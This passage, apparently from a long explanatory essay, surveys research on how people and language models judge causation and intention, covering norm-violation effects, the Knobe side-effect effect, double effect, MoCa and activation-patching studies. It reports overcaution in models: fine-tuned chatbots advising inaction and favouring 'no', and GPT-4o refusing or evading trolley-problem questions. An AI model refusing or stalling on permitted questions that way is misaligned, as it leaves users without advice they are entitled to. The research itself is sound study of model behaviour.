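| Only Billy breaks a rule | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Only Suzy breaks a rule | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Changing the invented chances would change the exact numbers but not the direction of each effect. When both acts are needed, Billy is more of a cause if he breaks a rule, as in the pen story, and less of a cause if Suzy breaks one, as with Alex's coin. Earlier experiments had also found that Suzy's rule-breaking no longer makes Billy less of a cause when either act is enough. Nobody had tested the remaining prediction, that Billy's own rule-breaking makes him less of a cause when either act is enough.

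In one story from Icard and colleagues, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at 9 a.m. and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up, and a motion detector goes off. In one version it takes two people in the room to trigger the detector, and in another it takes only one. In the comparison versions, Billy is also supposed to be there. Each participant read one version of one of four such stories and rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" or an equivalent statement. A second experiment replaced the forbidden acts with unlikely events, such as a high dice roll.

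| | Event was normal | Event broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules, either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Likelihood, both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Likelihood, either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The ratings reversed as predicted in both experiments, but they fell less than they rose. For rules, the fall was about half a standard deviation and the rise was 1.1. The evidence on likelihood is a little weaker because the analysis excluded 110 of that experiment's 480 participants for failing the comprehension questions.

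In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) derive the pen result differently. They build on Halpern's idea that causal models need information about what is normal, and they rank a cause higher when the situation that shows it to be a cause is more normal. A morning when the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than one when the assistant does, so the professor ranks higher as a cause.

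### Does blame come first?

Other explanations of the pen story are less flattering. Mark Alicke and colleagues (2011) argued that people want to blame the professor for breaking the rule, and that this wish inflates their judgement of what he caused. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) put the effect down to how people understand the question. On their account, someone who hears "Who caused the problem?" may take it to mean "Who is accountable for it?" and so answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind, without being mistaken about the causes. Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose (2012) went further and tied the ordinary use of "cause" to responsibility. If they are right, the person hasn't misunderstood the question either.

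All of these accounts fit the pen story but have trouble with the single-person motion detector. Billy disobeyed his boss there too, so he should attract at least as much blame as a Billy who was told to come in, and his causal rating should be at least as high, but it was lower. The alarm would have gone off without him, which could reduce his blame, but this doesn't explain the lower rating because it is equally true of the Billy who followed the rules. Unlikely dice rolls are also awkward for these accounts, since nobody thinks a die deserves blame.

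When both acts are needed, the formula also predicts that Billy's rule-breaking raises his score much more if Suzy breaks a rule too (from 0.36 to 0.84) than if she follows the rules (from 0.84 to 0.96). This prediction is hard to reach by thinking about blame. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found robust evidence of the pattern among 1,000 people who read about moral norms and 3,000 who read about things that worked or failed to work as they should. An experiment with 1,008 people, in a paper co-written by Knobe and Icard, also supported it.

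Some evidence also supports the blame accounts. In one of Icard and colleagues' stories, Billy's act involved stealing from a friend, but the outcome was good (a car started). Stealing still raised his causal rating, but by less than rule-breaking did in the other stories. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a bad act with a good result, the sort of motive Alicke had in mind. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, cite findings that, when asked about causes, people judge someone more harshly for doing something abnormal knowingly than for doing it in ignorance. Ignorance is a familiar excuse from blame, but it is less clear why it would affect how easily people can imagine the act not happening. *Following the FAD* presents variations on a simple scenario in which theories based on normality, including Halpern and Hitchcock's, give different answers from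 ordinary people, and argues that adding responsibility repairs these theories.

Icard and colleagues accept that more than one process may be involved. The reversal is good evidence that blame cannot be the whole explanation, but the stolen battery suggests that blame is part of it. Using causal ratings to explain blame therefore risks being circular, just like calling an omission a cause only because it broke a duty.

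### MoCa and what it measured

Nie and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models select causes as people do. They took 144 stories about causation from 20 cognitive science papers and 62 moral dilemmas from another four, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people online for each one. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on it, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Most people say yes when asked whether Billy caused it to break.

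Two experts labelled each causal story on six factors:

- whether the outcome needed all the events or any one of them
- whether the agent knew that the act broke a norm
- whether the norm was prescriptive or statistical
- whether the event was normal
- whether it was an action or an omission
- whether it came early or late

The researchers classed each story as "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" based on people's answers. A story was ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and otherwise it took the majority's answer. GPT-4 did best among the models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, matching people's class on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones.

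Those figures are low even compared with guessing. Fifty of the 144 causal stories had "no" as the human answer, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 35%. Of the 62 moral stories, 29 were ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47% and beaten GPT-4. The three-class score penalizes a model for giving firm answers where people split. For the stories with a clear majority, the researchers also measured how well a model's answers separated the "yes" stories from the "no" stories, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.61 for causation and 0.74 for morality, which is better than chance but still far from matching people's judgments.

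An overall score cannot show *why* a model disagrees with people, so Nie and colleagues also calculated the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, of each factor:

AMCE = average probability of "yes" in stories with the feature − average probability of "yes" in stories without it

Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in two stories where the event was abnormal, and 0.6 and 0.3 in two where it was normal. The averages are 0.70 and 0.45, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of abnormality is 0.25. The AMCE for people was also 0.25, meaning that they were on average 25 percentage points more likely to say an event was the cause when it was abnormal.

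Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022, favoured abnormal events as causes more strongly than people or any other model did. Three small models (text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and Alpaca-7B) did not favour them, perhaps because they could not identify which event had broken the norm. People were more likely to call an event a cause when the norm was prescriptive. GPT-4, Claude-v1 and text-davinci-002 showed the same tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT strongly favoured events involving statistical norms. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 come from the same family and differ in their fine-tuning, so training a model to be a better assistant may change which events it picks as causes.

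In the moral dilemmas, people generally found a harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model clearly showed this preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm done by personal force, such as pushing someone.

The larger models' disagreements with people do not seem to come from misreading the stories. When the researchers asked models to explain answers that differed from people's, text-curie-001 got the facts of the story wrong in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-4 in none. Given a few examples, text-davinci-002 could label the causal factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy. A model can notice that an event broke a rule without giving that fact as much weight as people do.

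The AMCE compares different stories from different experiments, so the stories with abnormal events may also differ in other ways. It also averages over stories in which the outcome needed every event and stories in which one event was enough, and rule-breaking has opposite effects in the two kinds. In Icard and colleagues' data, the rise of 2.24 points and the fall of 0.93 would average to a rise of about 0.66. A model that treated rule-breakers as more of a cause in every story would therefore show a larger AMCE than people do, and it would seem to exaggerate human judgement when it had missed the reversal.

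### The motion detector again, with four models

Almeida and colleagues tested for the reversal directly in one of the eight experiments they reran on four models. The other experiments covered topics such as intention, consent and hindsight. The team wanted to know whether explanations of human judgement also apply to models or whether models need their own. For most experiments, they first correlated the models' average ratings with people's across all versions of the stories. They then repeated the original statistical tests and checked whether changing the facts affected models' and people's ratings by different amounts. They chose experiments that had available data and could distinguish between the two possibilities, but did not select them systematically.

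For causation the models read the four stories about rules, each in four versions. Where both acts were needed, all four models gave Billy a higher causal rating when he broke a rule, although the effect was uncertain for Claude 2.1. They split where either act was enough:

| | Correlation with people's ratings | Effect of rule-breaking when either act is enough (d) |
|---|---|---|
| People | | −0.5 |
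| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.01 | −0.48 |

(The figure for people follows from the means and standard deviations in the original experiment.)

GPT-4's ratings had by far the highest correlation with people's, but they got the direction of this effect wrong. GPT-4 rated Billy higher when he broke a rule, even when Suzy alone would have set off the detector. Claude 2.1's ratings had no overall correlation with people's, but they shifted in the same direction. A researcher who looked only at correlations would have picked GPT-4 as the best stand-in for human participants and then drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect the experiment was designed to test.

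The effects in Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 run in the human-like direction, but they are weak evidence. Both confidence intervals include zero, and 100 runs spread over 16 versions leave only about six runs per version. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are stronger because their intervals exclude zero.

Rule-breaking raised GPT-4's causal ratings whatever the causal structure, much as the blame accounts predicted for people. A wish to blame need not have produced this pattern, because GPT-4 may have learned that texts about rule-breaking usually go on to describe the rule-breaker as responsible. Structure also mattered, since the effect was larger when both acts were needed. In every run where nobody broke a rule, GPT-4 answered exactly 4, the midpoint, so those ratings did not distinguish between the causes.

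A later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seems to have erred in the other direction. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult test questions, includes causal stories with questions about what most people would say. Gemini answered 45% of these questions correctly. In some of the stories it got wrong, people would say that Zoe, who behaved abnormally, was a cause and that Alice was not. Gemini counted Alice as a cause because the outcome had depended on her too.

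The more recent *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models with people on a related skill, judging how probable causes and effects are. When a lawn is wet, for example, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. People make this adjustment only weakly, but most of the models made it strongly. People also tend to treat independent causes as linked, which most of the models did not do. The models were closer than people to the textbook rules of probability. The tasks did not involve singling out one cause, so the results don't show whether a model that reasons well about probable causes still names the person who broke a rule.

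### Advice to do nothing

People tend to name actions as causes more readily than omissions, and MoCa included this distinction as one of its factors. People also tend to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, which is called *omission bias*. Nie and colleagues noticed in a small number of explanations that models took a very passive stance, even when acting would have saved more people.

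Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

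The models also favored inaction in the nine other dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job, which helps a lot of people. People chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

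A preference for the word "no" could produce some of these results, because answering "no" to "Should I step in?" means advising inaction. In two further studies with 474 and 491 people, the researchers therefore also asked the questions in reverse. Models did have a separate bias towards "no". A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help, contradicting its own advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from the internet forum Reddit, reversing the question moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. The omission bias remained after the researchers accounted for the preference for "no".

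Both biases probably come from fine-tuning. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases of both kinds. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. All three come from one family of models, so the finding may not hold for other models.

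The preference for inaction also varies a good deal between models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man into its path, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, and o1-mini did in 40.1% of its replies.

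These questions are all about what someone should do. A model that advises against stepping in may still blame a bystander who failed to help, and it may or may not call the bystander's inaction a cause of the harm.

The bias towards "no" affects any study that relies on yes-or-no answers, including MoCa, and newer models still have biases in how they answer such questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Huang separately varied the word, its position on the page and the verdict it expresses, which all change together in an ordinary yes-or-no question. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models instead favoured one verdict, whichever word or position expressed it, and reversing the question hardly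 changed their answers. Asking the models to reason first changed these biases but didn't remove them. When models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified the replies, the results agreed well with a graded rating scale (median correlation 0.87).

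## What counts as intending a harm

The spiteful cook and the indifferent cook serve the same dish, and both know it will make the guest ill. But the spiteful cook wants the illness for its own sake, as an *end*. People also aim at harms as a *means*. Suppose a sixth cook, the scheming cook, wants to go home early and knows that the owner closes the kitchen whenever a guest falls ill. This cook takes no pleasure in the illness but needs it for the plan to work. The indifferent cook doesn't need the illness, so for that cook it is only a side effect.

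A person intends an outcome if they aim at it as an end or a means. Foreseeing the outcome, even with certainty, is not enough, so the Model Penal Code classes the indifferent cook's state of mind as knowledge rather than purpose.

### A test for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this distinction into a counterfactual test. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to it. To apply the test, we assume that the outcome that would follow from the act will occur whatever the person does, and check whether some alternative is then at least as good from their point of view. If so, they acted in order to bring the outcome about.

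This requires a number for how much each person cares about each result. Suppose the spiteful cook values the guest's illness at 10 and the trouble of cooking with peanuts at −1. The scheming cook values going home early at 10 and the illness at −2. The indifferent cook values getting dinner out on time at 5 and the illness at −2, and only the peanut dish is ready.

| Cook | Serve peanuts | Serve something else | Serve something else, but the guest falls ill anyway | Illness intended? |
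|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 9 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Scheming | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Indifferent | 3 | 0 | −2 | No |

If the guest were going to fall ill anyway, the spiteful cook would save the trouble and serve something else. The scheming cook would gain nothing from the peanuts, because the kitchen would close either way. The indifferent cook would still serve them, because anything else would be late. This cook intends to get dinner out on time, and would choose a dish without peanuts if it could be ready on time, because that would be worth 5 rather than 3.

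The gambling cook would happily have served a sauce without peanuts, so that cook doesn't intend the illness either. The forgetful cook and the misled cook don't intend it because people can intend only outcomes they think possible. The test therefore separates purpose from knowledge, recklessness, negligence and innocent error, but it does not rank those four.

The simple version fails when someone has two motives and either would be enough. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under the simple version, he therefore intends neither death. Their full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, when held fixed together, removes the reason to act. Here the set contains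 both deaths, so Louis intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, the set would contain only that death.

The definition needs further conditions to handle other cases. Suppose a surgeon performs a risky operation on a cancer patient, who dies. The surgeon acted in order to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. The definition therefore counts a result as intended only if it is the one the agent would most like among those the agent thought possible. Intent also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay.

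### Double effect and the bomber's excuse

The *doctrine of double effect* gives the distinction moral weight. It permits an act with good and bad effects if the good outweighs the bad and the agent intends the good effects but does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means. Philosophers usually explain it with two bombers. The tactical bomber destroys an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians next door. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The doctrine can permit the tactical raid but not the terror raid, even if both would shorten the war equally.

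Many people share that judgement, and they make a similar one about the trolley problem. In a version called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main track, and the five people survive only because the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. The death toll is the same as in the ordinary version, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in *loop*.

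The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described how a terror bomber could deny intending to kill civilians. The bomber could say that he only needs the enemy to *think* the civilians are dead until the war is over, and that he would be delighted if they came back to life afterwards. On this account, their deaths are a side effect of making them seem dead. If people may describe their aims this finely, hardly anyone who kills for a purpose intends a death. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*.

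Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, too, the bomber does not intend the deaths if the model has separate variables for being dead and seeming dead. They find the same in the loop case. If the trolley hitting the man and his death are separate variables, the person at the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, but if a single variable covers both, that person intends his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that a single variable suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This suggestion does not help with the bomber, because he has imagined his victims seeming dead without being dead.

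Philippa Foot raised this difficulty in 1967 with a story about cavers who dynamite a man stuck in the only exit. She thought it ridiculous for them to claim that they meant to blow him to pieces but not to kill him, because the two are too close to separate. That seems right about the dynamite, since being blown to pieces is a way of being killed. But people can seem dead without being dead, so the bomber can still claim to intend only that they seem dead.

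Warren Quinn (1989) changed the doctrine instead. In his version, what matters is whether the agent intends to involve people in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement, when the agent can foresee that it will harm them. The terror bomber does this however he describes his aim, but the tactical bomber does not, because his raid would go just as well if nobody lived near the factory. This change deals with the excuse, but it turns the doctrine into a rule against harmfully using people rather than one against intending harm. By contrast, John Finnis and some other Catholic philosophers accept a narrow account of intention and say that causing an unintended death can still be wrong because it is unfair to the victim.

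### Scanlon on permissibility and blame

T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that double effect gives intention the wrong role in determining whether an act is permissible. He builds on Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target. It would be absurd to tell the pilot that the answer depends on what he would intend as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know how many people will die and what the raid will achieve. Scanlon thinks facts like these normally settle whether an act is permissible.

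Intention instead affects what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, which is the significance that the agent's reasons for doing it have for other people. Blame is a response to this meaning. For Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that their attitudes have damaged their relationship with others, and to change one's own attitude towards them accordingly. The spiteful cook's act and the indifferent cook's act are impermissible for the same reason, which is that nothing justifies making the guest ill. But the guest learns something worse about the spiteful cook and has more reason to end a friendship with that cook. Someone who agreed with Scanlon could therefore rate the two cooks equally on permissibility and very differently on blame.

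Scanlon also explains why double effect is attractive. People use a moral principle both to decide what they may do and to criticise how someone else decided. The terror bomber counted the civilians' deaths in favour of the raid, which is a terrible way to think, and people easily mistake this fault in his reasoning for what makes the raid impermissible.

Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes matter indirectly to permissibility. A bomber who wants civilians dead will aim again if they move to a shelter, so his intention helps predict what he will do. Discrimination is harder for his view to explain. An employer who rejects an applicant out of racial contempt seems to act impermissibly because of that contempt, even if another employer could have rejected the same applicant for a good reason. Scanlon's defenders can reply that applicants are entitled to a decision on their merits. But then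 whether the rejection was permissible depends partly on the employer's reason.

### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 Joshua Knobe published an experiment that complicated the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

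The effect on the environment is a side effect in both versions. The chairman would have started the programme even if it had made no difference to the environment, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test he intends neither the harm nor the help. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of the two versions. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally.

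*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also describes Knobe's second experiment, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant who gives his soldiers an order. In one version he knows the order will put them in the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. Both times he says he doesn't care about that effect. In the first version, 77% of people said he brought it about intentionally, compared with 30% in the second. Large multinational teams have since replicated the chairman result, which philosophers call the *Knobe effect* or the side-effect effect.

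"Intentionally" may not mean quite the same as "with the intention of". Hugh McCann (2005) found that people were less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it *intentionally*. Part of the puzzle is therefore about the word "intentionally", which people often use when they assign blame.

### Why harm seems more intentional than help

One explanation is that blame distorts the judgement. People are angry with the chairman, and calling the harm intentional justifies their anger. In Knobe's experiments, people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that even professional French judges were more inclined to call a side effect intentional when the harm was more severe. This looks like a mistake, because judges are supposed to assess intent separately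 from severity. Ngo and colleagues (2015) linked judgements that a harmful side effect was intentional to activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. But Liane Young and colleagues (2006) found evidence against this explanation. Patients whose emotional responses were impaired by damage to the front of the brain still called harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, as most people do.

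Knobe came to think that the concept of intentional action is itself partly moral, so nothing is being distorted. In a version of this view he developed with Dean Pettit, people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude they expect of anyone. They expect people to be against harming the environment, so someone who doesn't care is more in favour of it than he should be. They also expect people to be in favour of helping it, so someone equally indifferent is less in favour than he should be. Pettit and Knobe (2009) found similar differences when they asked whether the chairman "decided" to harm or help the environment and whether he was "in favour" of doing so. Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen (2006) found the effect in children of four and five, which suggests that it is part of the ordinary concept and does not come from a sophisticated wish to hold someone to account.

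Richard Holton (2010) proposed that people are responding to the breaking of a norm. He argued that someone who knowingly breaks a norm does so intentionally, whatever their reasons, but that people follow a norm intentionally only if it guides what they do. The chairman was guided by profit. The best evidence for this proposal comes from a story about an evil norm, in which a businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change to increase profits, knowing that it will break a law meant to identify people for the concentration camps. Most people told Knobe that the man broke the law intentionally. When the change happened to comply with the law, most said that he did not comply intentionally. Breaking that law was good, so blame can hardly explain these answers.

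But the effect also appears without any apparent norm. Edouard Machery (2008) described a thirsty customer who orders the largest smoothie in the shop. When told that it now costs a dollar more, he says he doesn't care. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the drink instead came with a free cup he didn't care about, fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Machery concluded that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost the agent accepted. Pettit and Knobe could also explain the result, because people normally prefer not to pay more.

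No single account explains all of this evidence well. The Nazi law and smoothie cases show that anger cannot fully explain judgements of intent, though the results from the French judges suggest that it contributes. If the concept of intention is partly moral, then "he did it intentionally" is not a wholly independent reason for blame. Judgements of cause had the same kind of circularity.

### When every run gives the same answer

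Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman story to their four models, 100 times each. In every run, the model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, then answered yes or no on whether the harm or help was intentional. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional in every valid run and the help intentional in none. Llama 2 showed a smaller gap, with a Cramér's V of 0.39, where 0 means no difference between the versions and 1 means a perfect split. Knobe's figures for people give about 0.59.

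Claude 2.1 separated blame from praise much less than people did, and in the help version it gave the same middling praise rating of 3 every time. Yet its answers about intention split perfectly between the harm and help versions. A stronger tendency to blame does not explain that split, at least in this model.

Some uniform answers don't agree with the human majority. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports GPT-3.5's answers to the same pair of stories. In the harm version, every run gave the chairman the highest level of blame. In the help version, 99.2% of 516 runs gave him the highest level of praise, although people give him very little. The paper calls this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treats a question on which people differ as if it had one right answer.

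Uniform answers make it hard to compare a model with people. If a model's ratings never vary, their standard deviation is zero, and calculating Cohen's d would require dividing by zero. The planned analysis in the GPT-3.5 study became unusable for a similar reason. Yes-or-no answers still give percentages, but uniform ones can only give 0% or 100%. Among people, the lieutenant story produced a slightly smaller gap than the chairman story, and a model that answers 100% and 0% to both cannot show that difference. Uniform answers also leave out minority views, such as that of the nearly one-fifth of Knobe's participants who thought the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. A psychologist might well want to know who they were and why they thought so.

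Asking about the same idea in 20 differently worded stories would be far more informative than asking about the chairman 2,000 times, because repeated runs all sample from the same probabilities.

Models newer than those of 2023 still have this problem. Liu and colleagues ran ten recent models on 12 classic experiments, including the chairman study. The models tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost completely. The best set-up scored 0.265 on a measure of how well effect sizes match, whereas a perfect human replication would score about 0.93 after allowing for sampling noise. Giving each simulated participant an age, gender and education helped nine of the ten models reach the same conclusions as the original experiments. Adding a life story did not reliably help further, and raising the temperature had no consistent effect.

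The models identified most of these studies. Almeida and colleagues used Knobe's wording, which philosophers have reprinted and debated for years, so their models may have been recalling his result. Liu and colleagues doubt that recall explains much in general, because models often failed to reproduce the results of experiments they could identify. But recall is hard to rule out for a single yes-or-no question with a well-known answer.

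### Looking for the effect inside a model

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the origin of the effect in models whose internal workings can be inspected. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B before and after fine-tuning, using 80 short stories from Ngo and colleagues' experiments, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Each model rated every story 283 times, to match the number of people in the earlier research.

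The effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones:

| | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Smallest gap after swapping in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study with 20 of the same stories, people rated harmful side effects 7.62 on average and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral had only about half that gap, although Raimondi and colleagues describe models as often amplifying human biases. The comparison is rough because the human study had only 22 participants.

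Fine-tuning raised Mistral's average rating from 3.61 to 8.06 for harmful side effects and from 3.55 to 6.39 for helpful ones, which opened a gap between the two. All three fine-tuned models rated helpful side effects well above the human average.

The pattern held in models of other sizes. The gap was close to zero in the pretrained versions of a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, and fine-tuning raised it to 1.70 and 3.08. In a Gemma with 27 billion parameters it went from 0.39 to 6.07, nearly twice the human figure.

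To find where in the network this happens, the researchers recorded each model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the harmful stories and for the helpful stories. This difference was small at every layer of the pretrained models but large in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models.

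The researchers then tested whether these layers affect the answer. They ran a story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the same model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the pretrained model's, and the remaining fine-tuned layers produced a rating. They did this for every story, calculated the gap, and repeated the process at the next layer. In each model, swapping the activations at the right layer removed almost all of the gap.

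This is good evidence that the effect in these models' answers depends on fine-tuning. It agrees with the comparison of Llama versions, where only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". But it does not show that fine-tuning created the effect. Pretrained models are poor at following instructions, and one that barely understands the rating task will give similar numbers to every story, even if it has absorbed the human pattern from its training text. Raimondi and colleagues think that fine-tuning amplifies a difference latent in the pretrained model. They leave open which stage of fine-tuning is responsible.

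Replacing the activations at layer 15 falls well short of showing that a bias sits in one layer. The activations at a given layer carry forward the results of all the layers before it, so the replacement discards everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 15 layers. This leaves a hybrid with pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper layers. The gap disappears in the hybrid, which shows that it depends on the fine-tuned lower layers. However, the gap would also fall to zero if the hybrid gave every story the same rating.

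Raimondi and colleagues checked for general damage with four standard benchmarks. Average scores fell by about a percentage point or less, except in Gemma, where they fell by 1.5 points. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral lost almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and gained 6 on a test of general knowledge. Both changes moved its scores back towards those of its pretrained version, as one would expect of a hybrid.

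Harmful and helpful stories also differ in wording, since only the harmful ones contain words like "kill". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which examines 14 open models, warns that a component that changes a moral answer may be responding to moral content, to normative judgement of any kind, or merely to a cue word. The Bologna experiment does not separate these possibilities, so it also can't show which of the competing explanations of the effect in people is correct. Stories like the one about the Nazi law, where the norm-breaking act is the good one, would be a better test.

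### Do models care whether a harm was a means?

The chairman story varies whether a side effect is good or bad. The earlier *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the features that matter to double effect. Its OffTheRails benchmark has 50 scenarios in eight versions each, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to stop someone else from causing it. GPT-4 filled in a causal template for each scenario, but it couldn't reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately.

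One study tested ten scenarios on 100 people and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The people and the models rated whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. All the harms were mild, because severe harms can hide the effects of other factors.

| Estimated difference in people's ratings | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means compared with side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
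| Avoidable compared with inevitable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Action compared with omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

People judged a harm less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end, as the doctrine of double effect predicts, but the effect was small. Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger effect, even on judgments of intention. People did not show the predicted bias against action. Both models showed the same broad pattern for means and for avoidable harm, and no clear effect of action. The models' intention ratings were less informative than their permissibility ratings because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible score.

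The way the stories are written may partly explain the weak effect of means. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it and disappoints them. The "means" version presents this as necessary to improve the facilities. But the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities, so a careful reader could take it for a side effect. In the omission versions, Noor fails to stop a colleague's renovation, which is not much like letting a trolley roll on.

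MoCa had found no model that clearly preferred harm as a side effect. Trolley cases show a sharper but imperfect contrast. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in which GPT-4o had advised pulling the lever in fewer than half of its replies, and found that most of the other replies were refusals or evasions. When the prompt described the situation instead of just naming the trolley problem, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever every time. It never advised pushing a man into the trolley's path under any wording tested. Two reasoning models did advise pushing him when the prompt described the situation, o3-mini in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%.

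GPT-4o's answers fit the doctrine of double effect, but they also fit a simple aversion to pushing people, since the man's death is a means only in the case that involves a push. The loop version would separate the two explanations, because the man's death is a means there but nobody pushes him.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, never answered yes to "Should I push?" in the described version, but it said yes 92% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was morally permissible. This resembles Scanlon's distinctions between questions, but it is probably weak evidence that the model draws them, because in the lever case it kept answering "yes" even after Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant.

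### When the story leaves the motive open

Knobe's chairman says he doesn't care about harming the environment, and OffTheRails states how the harm comes about. In ordinary life people usually have to guess at motives, and recent models seem to guess more charitably than people do.

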